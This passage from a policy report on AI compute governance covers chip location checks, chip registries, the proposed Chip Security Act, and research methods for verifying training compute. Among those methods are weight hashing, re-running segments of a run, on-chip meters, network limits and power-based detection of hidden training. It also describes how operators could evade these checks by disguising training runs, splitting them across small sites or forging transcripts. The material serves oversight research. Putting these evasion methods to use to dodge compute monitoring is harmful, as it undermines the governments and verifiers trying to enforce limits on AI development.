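| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The network through which a server connects | The operator can send the traffic through another country |
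| Satellite positioning | The receiver's position, often to within metres | Signals are weak indoors, and someone can imitate them |
| Signed reply and delay | The chip's maximum distance from a landmark | The chip must be on and connected, and its key must be secret |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | Slow and expensive, and the owner can move the chips later |

An IP address is easy to check, and an unexpected one may expose a careless smuggler, but the check is no use against a careful one. Nvidia says its GPUs have no tracking hardware, so satellite positioning would require adding receivers to the servers, with antennas on the roof. The operator would control the roof, and each receiver would show the position of its antenna rather than that of the chip.

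Delay checks and inspections work well together. A daily check could cover every chip that was running and connected, which no team of inspectors could do, and inspectors could then concentrate on the sites with missing chips. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 bought servers over two years. If those servers had been due to report every day, Supermicro could have noticed the first missing ones before shipping the rest.

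But new servers often stay in their boxes for weeks before installation, as Huang told the Senate, and they cannot reply during that time. A seller would need to set a deadline for each server's first report and send someone to check on any server that missed it.

### Chip registries

People can notice that a chip is missing only if they know it should have responded to a check. Nvidia's list of its sales to Megaspeed was incomplete, so software that checked every chip on the list could have found no problem even if unlisted chips were missing. A chip registry, which records each chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to disposal, would provide the full list.

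| Event | What the registry would record | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip model, serial number and public key | Chip designer |
| Assembly | Which chips are in which server | Server maker |
| Sale or move | New owner, its ultimate parent, the date and the address | Seller and buyer |
| Repair | The faulty chip and its replacement | Server maker or repair company |
| Disposal | Proof that someone destroyed the chip | Owner or recycler |

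Without the entries for repair and disposal, a smuggler could declare working chips broken and sell them. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, falsely declaring 1% broken would give the smuggler 1,000 to sell.

Most of this information already exists, scattered among companies. Gigabyte, for example, should know who first bought the GB300 rack in Shanghai, but would not tell Bloomberg. With a registry, an investigator could have looked up the first buyer in minutes. Later owners might still be missing, since a smuggler would not register a sale to China. In the OBON case, a registry would probably have kept listing Company-1 as the owner, but inspectors could have asked to see specific serial numbers from a list that Company-1 had not supplied.

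Someone would have to keep the record. Nvidia knows the most about its own chips, but it earns money from the buyers it would have to report, and it has no access to AMD's records. BIS could combine the records of all American designers and compel companies to supply them. Foreign governments may dislike giving an American agency a list of their computing infrastructure. An international body might suit them better, but it would take years to set up.

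BIS may also have too few staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees to carry out the March 2026 version of the bill, costing $12 million through 2031. The tasks it lists for them include writing regulations, processing licences and preparing reports, but not running a registry. If a million chips abroad had to reply every day and one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, BIS would have 1,000 false alarms a day, or 100 for each new employee. Operators would need time to repair faults before BIS heard about them, but a smuggler could use that time to move chips.

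### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, proposed the Act in May 2025. The original text would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025)). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a longer version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

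In June, Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the House's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares the three versions. It relies partly on the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), which quotes the March text and compares it with the original.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
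| What Commerce must require | Location verification | One of several mechanisms | One of several mechanisms |
| Reports to BIS when a check fails | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Study of better mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Must Commerce then require them? | Yes | No | No |

The June text would require Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days of the Act becoming law, propose regulations within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. From then on, an advanced data centre chip could go to or move within a foreign country only if it had a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

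A chip security mechanism need not be part of the chip. The text gives four options:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- location verification by delay, with a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

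Under the second option, an American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips until their disposal. The text calls these company assurances "attestations", but they are not cryptographic signatures from a chip.

Commerce can choose different methods for different regions and companies. It might accept a statement from an American cloud company in Germany and require delay checks from a neocloud in Malaysia. The methods must also be feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Fleet Intelligence may matter here because Nvidia will find it hard to argue that software it already requires customers to use is infeasible.

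Commerce could also keep a registry of each chip's location and current end user, and demand information for it from anyone who designs, makes, sells or guards the chips. The registry is optional, but Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that it should be compulsory because the records could later help to verify an international treaty.

Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would let operators prepare for them. The criticism is sensible given the alleged preparations in the Supermicro case, but Commerce could address it in its regulations by requiring inspections at short notice. It would be harder to fix the slow timetable in the March and June versions, under which Commerce might not require better mechanisms until four years after the Act became law.

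The Act is not law yet. On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported in Bloomberg that it had cleared the last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on December 3. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed little, but Congress had not published the final wording. The Act had also come through the stage when the White House typically lobbies for final changes. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law in December with the June deadlines, Commerce will have until December 2027 to issue the first requirement.

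### Objections and replies

Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's new requirement makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, but it is still partly untested. Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence with cooperative customers such as Lambda, which wanted to find faulty chips and had no reason to deceive the software. Their experience is weak evidence of how well the tool works against an operator that is trying to hide something. Commerce could test this before the final rule by paying an independent team to try to fool the tool.

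A more basic objection is that smugglers can ignore the system. A chip does not need Fleet Intelligence to work, so a company in China could run its servers without the agent or any outside connection. The check would then show that the chips were missing, but not where they were, and nobody could switch them off. The Act would also do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of restricted chips probably in China already. Supporters can reply that most smuggling rings seem to rely on a buyer who looks respectable and places repeated orders. Such a buyer would have to explain the first missing servers before it could get more.

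The Chinese government sees location checks as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and referred to calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and opposed adding kill switches, arguing that hackers could use them too. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will work, or physical changes to hardware for location verification. That may not reassure Beijing, because the text does not forbid Commerce from requiring these measures under other powers. The Act would also cover chips that American companies lawfully sell to China, which could give Beijing another reason to discourage purchases.

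Security and privacy concerns also arise outside China. An agent on every server is one more program that an attacker could exploit, and its readings may reveal business secrets. For example, a competitor that saw how busy a developer's chips were could guess when a large training run had started. The security firm Lava could detect the B300s in China Telecom's network because someone had left Nvidia monitoring software open to outsiders. Publishing the agent's code helps customers see what data leaves their servers, but not what Nvidia does with it.

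A location check needs much less information than Fleet Intelligence collects. The landmark has to receive only a signed random number, and BIS has to learn only which chip replied and how quickly. Nvidia could reduce the privacy problem by letting operators run the location check without sending data on temperature, power and use. The June text would require Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops the later, stricter mechanisms, and to consider national laws that keep data within a country's borders.

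American companies also worry that customers will buy elsewhere if the checks are a nuisance. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness. Commerce would also have to meet other conditions, including giving Congress detailed figures 30 days in advance. The bill's supporters expect the opposite. According to the findings in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The June text would have Commerce recommend such changes but would not oblige it to make them, so a Malaysian operator that installed the software might still wait as long for its licence as one that did not.

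## Proposals to verify the computing used in a training run

A registry or a location check can show that 10,000 H100s are in a building in Johor, but not whether they trained a large model, served customers or stood idle. To find that out, assessors still rely mostly on what the developer declares. Researchers have proposed several ways to check these declarations and have tested some of them, but so far only on small numbers of chips or in simulations.

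### What developers must declare

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the computing used for training. The provider must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains.

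The United States had a similar requirement for 15 months. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, also had to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California has since passed a law that regulates developers whose training runs exceed 10^26 FLOP.

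An assessor can test whether a declared figure is plausible, as with DeepSeek-V3, but the figure also depends on what the developer counts, such as whether it includes the calculations that chips often repeat during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The counting method could determine whether a model as close to the EU threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls above or below it.

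### How complete an inventory has to be

To check a declaration against the hardware, an assessor needs to know how much computing the hardware could have done:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. For 100,000 H100s that run at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the result is:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

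If the inventory of chips is 99% complete, the missing 1,000 H100s could do 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the same 90 days, almost as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. The table shows how many missing H100s a hidden run of a given size would need, again at 40% utilisation.

| Size of hidden run | Missing H100s, 90 days | Missing H100s, one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 800 |
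| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 8,000 |

The inventory therefore has to be accurate to within a fixed number of chips, whatever the total. A gap of 3,250 chips is about 3% of this cluster but only 0.015% of the 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first count at Megaspeed could have done 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days even if they had all been H100s, and many were faster.

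Even a complete inventory would not show how hard the chips worked. Suppose the developer declares one run that kept all 100,000 chips busy for 90 days at 38% utilisation. If the chips actually achieved 40%, they finished the run four and a half days early. In that time the whole cluster could do another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as the 1,000 missing chips could do in 90 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable utilisation among the problems researchers still have to solve.

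The proposals divide verification into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the declared work happened as described, and that no chips did undeclared work at known or hidden sites. Re-running parts of a training run helps with the first task. Meters, network limits and power measurements help mainly with the second.

### Training logs and re-running

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme on which much of the later work builds. It has five steps:

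1. At random moments, firmware on each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory.
2. The firmware turns the copy into a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same weights can produce. It stores the hash on the chip or sends it, signed, to a server that the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and copies of the weights from different stages.
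4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The developer must produce a transcript that leads to each hash, and the verifier re-runs parts of it to see whether it really does.

The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them could load a harmless model just beforehand.

Inspectors need to check only a small random sample of chips, just as a few random tests would have exposed Supermicro's alleged dummies. About 3,800 H100s running at full speed could do 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If each chip logs a hash of its weights every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one hash from the run. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. This calculation applies only to runs that use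 at least twice the legal limit of computing, because a hash from the first half of a run would not show that the developer exceeded the limit.

Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, which is somewhat more computing power than the world had at the end of 2025. Under that assumption, catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

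Re-running the entire training would cost as much as the original, so the verifier checks only samples. *SciCheck* (2026) describes how to do this without letting the developer prepare. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each, along with a list of the data used. It then publishes a hash that commits it to all these records. After that, a random number that nobody could have known in advance determines which segments the verifier will check. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the segment and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. If the developer fabricated 5% of the segments, checking 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one fabricated segment.

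Even an honest developer's segment will not match exactly. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes training a model twice with the same software, data, starting point and random seed. The two runs' losses (a measure of a model's errors) agreed to the fourth digit, but the weights differed. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to hide cheating within them. DeepSeek says it designed V4's training software to avoid such differences, so developers can reduce the problem.

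Ruling out a forged transcript, in which the developer chooses false data or code so that the sampled segments still pass verification, is harder. Shavit thought such forgeries would be difficult but did not prove it, and Baker and colleagues still consider detecting them an open problem. Verifiers would also have to trust the logging firmware, which a chip designer would write and sign. According to Ansari, no existing system can verify training at the scale of the largest models without excessive cost.

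Re-running a declared training run can confirm it but cannot rule out undeclared ones, so Shavit's scheme also needs logs from randomly chosen chips and a full list of existing chips.

### Meters on the chip

A meter that counted each chip's operations would remove the uncertainty about utilisation. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations and memory accesses for debugging. This is the cheapest design, but firmware can reach the counters, so an owner who controls the firmware could falsify them.
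- **A separate processor.** It would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and watch its instructions and data. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip.
- **Many small security blocks.** Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors and would deduct work from an allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but their small size leaves little room for protection against physical attacks.

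Nobody has yet shown a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had one.

Assessors using a meter also need to know which operations belong to the same training run. If each of 100,000 chips reports 3 × 10^21 operations, they may have trained one model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP or a hundred models of 3 × 10^24. Assessors would have to combine the count with Shavit's hashes or with records of which chips exchanged data.

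In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" that would have chips enforce a limit on computing as well as measure it. Chips would stop when a run reached a set number of operations, and some would need a licence to keep working. They concede that the hardware is not ready. A chip that someone can switch off remotely also raises the objections that Nvidia and Beijing have already made to kill switches, and checking a declaration does not require remote shutdown.

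### Network limits and taps

Large training runs need much faster links between chips than most other AI work. A chip that answers users' questions needs to exchange large amounts of data with only a few dozen or a few hundred others. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Links inside a pod would be fast, and those to the outside would have just enough capacity for text.

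The US government once considered limiting links between groups of chips to 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, exchanging results after one training step would take 22 minutes for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. A training run needs many thousands of these exchanges, so it would take too long to be useful.

Inspectors could enforce these limits with ordinary network equipment, visits and cameras, without having to see any code. They would have to be sure nobody had added a cable. The limits would also hinder lawful work with images and video, and developers could get round them by using training methods that exchange results less often.

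The alternative is to leave the network as it is and monitor it. Baker and colleagues describe taps that copy the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare the data with the declared work. Both sides would have to examine the taps for hidden functions, since each tap handles the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers still have to work out how to confirm from the copied data that a cluster did only what its owner declared.

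### Telling training from other work

A verifier could also try to recognise training from its physical effects. In each training step, the chips calculate intensively and then draw less power while they exchange results. They also update the model's weights, which does not happen when the model answers questions. Three studies in 2026 tested whether an outsider could detect these effects and whether an operator could disguise them.

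Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier.

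In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and recorded the current ten million times a second. They preferred not to rely on the chip's own readings because the operator's software could fake them or replay old ones.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a much slower meter for a whole facility. They looked for the rhythm of the training steps, about one per second, in simulated power data.

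| Study | Result without disguise | Result for the hardest disguises | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% | The chip's readings and the software that sends them |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Its own probe inside the server |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day | Its own meter at the site |

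In the first study, the disguises that were hardest to detect came from an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training on several GPUs was much easier to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because training large models takes many GPUs, although the largest test used only eight.

Disguising a training run also makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the third study, the only disguise that worked against the new detector required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result in small-scale training. A developer trying to hide a 10^26 FLOP run would therefore need up to 3.7 times as many chip-hours, and would be more likely to leave other traces.

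The facility meter looks the most practical, because one device could monitor thousands of chips without touching them. However, Kimpson and colleagues mostly assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter does not change the signal. At a site such as Colossus 2, which has large batteries, the meter might have to go between the batteries and the servers. A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute check would also produce about three false alarms a day at a site that was following the rules, so the verifier would have to combine many checks before accusing anyone. Other machines with a regular rhythm can also trigger the detector.

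None of the three methods measures how much computing a run used. They would be most useful at a site whose owner says it does no large-scale training. If a developer openly trains models, the assessor would learn only that it was training, not whether the total was 9 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning makes the assessor's task harder, because the answers the model generates for it look like ordinary use.

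### How reviewers rate the methods

Baker and colleagues describe the advantages and drawbacks of each method, Ansari grades its readiness, and Scher and Thiergart estimate its feasibility and development time.

| Method | Baker and colleagues | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of the training | Works with existing chips; needs trusted clusters | Requires research and development | Medium, 1–5 years |
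| Logging or metering on the chip | Reveals the most; severe security problems | Requires research and development | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Network limits or taps | Taps could fit existing chips; the best versions need new hardware | Near-term outside the chip, speculative on it | High for limits, under 1 year |
| Classifying work from power and similar readings | Works with existing chips; needs new sensors | Usable now if the operator cooperates, near-term if not | High with temporary access to code, under 2 years |

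The reviewers disagree less than the table suggests. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about network limits because inspectors could impose them with ordinary equipment, and Ansari calls only the versions inside the chip speculative. Scher and Thiergart also rate classification highly on the condition that inspectors first see the code while recording the chips' normal power use, and later look for departures from that pattern.

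Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion or published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The three studies have begun to fill those gaps, although the third used only simulated data.

Baker and colleagues also recommend three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need no new technology. An engineer who worked on a hidden run knows more about it than any meter could record, but nobody knows how often such engineers would come forward.

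### Training spread over many sites

Many of these proposals assume that a large run happens in a large cluster that officials know about. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to restrict dangerous AI development, examined what happens if a developer divides the work among many small sites connected by the internet. Newer training methods make this possible by having each site work alone for a while and then exchange a compressed summary of its results.

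In his simulation, a determined developer could exceed the EU and Californian thresholds even if every site was too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. A run of 10^25 FLOP over an ordinary internet connection required about three times as much spending on hardware as the same run on a single cluster, and the cost rose steeply for larger runs. At present, a developer who can lawfully use one large cluster has no reason to split a run across small sites.

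The simulation goes far beyond what anyone has done in practice. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman is confident that developers could cross the thresholds but much less confident about the exact costs above 10^26 FLOP. His model assumes that the developer has enough good training data and is willing to keep a secret for up to two years.

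Even so, the analysis seriously weakens the case for detection methods that rely on the size of a cluster. Satellite images are already unreliable for sites below 100 megawatts, and a small site could pass for an ordinary office or workshop. Power meters help only at sites where the verifier has installed one. Rahman also expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and the developer can change its pattern.

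Chip tracking therefore becomes more important, since a registry lists a chip wherever it is. Spreading a run over many sites also requires more chips in total. If all the extra spending goes on chips, about 10,000 H100s, rather than 3,250, would have to be missing for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and a gap that large is easier to notice. If the chips had to prove their location regularly, officials could see the scattered sites, or see that thousands of chips had stopped responding.

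Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against governments. He also recommends surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and registration rules that count a site's memory as well as its speed. An operation spread across several sites needs more technicians, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might report it, and finding one site could lead investigators to the others.

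### Secrecy, cost and older chips

Developers' main objection is that verification would expose their secrets. A transcript that lets someone re-run a model would also let them copy it. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information to that of the locations of nuclear weapons, in a future where governments run AI projects.

One proposal is a data centre that both sides trust. The developer would submit its files, and the only output would be a yes or no. In principle this keeps the files secret, but two rival governments would have to agree on who built the computers, who wrote the software and who guards the building. Mathematical proofs that confirm a claim about a calculation and reveal nothing else could avoid this problem, but they are far too slow for large training runs. Measuring power use or limiting network speeds exposes much less of the developer's information.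 A trusted data centre should be easier to arrange for a domestic regulator that already handles trade secrets.

Shavit warns that logging could **slow training** if all the other chips have to wait while one saves its weights. In a cluster of 100,000 chips that each log once every ten days, one chip would log about every nine seconds. If each log stopped the whole run for a second, the developer would lose almost 12% of its computing time. A very large run involves so many chips that each could log far less often, and engineers might find a way to save the weights without stopping the other chips. Spot checks take little computing by comparison, because the verifier repeats only a small part of the run.

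Older chips are the hardest problem. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. A verifier therefore cannot rule out a hidden run small enough to use only these chips. Shavit expected them to matter less as newer chips became faster. But companies have since bought millions more chips without meters or weight logging, and Rahman points out that a developer can combine old and new chips in one run.

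Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip in less than two years. Baker and colleagues say that network taps and power sensors could also work with hardware already in use. All of these methods need the owner's cooperation, or at least access to the building, so they won't work on smuggled chips, whose owners will not volunteer them. If only 1% of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes smugglers took to China worked together for 90 days, they could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold.
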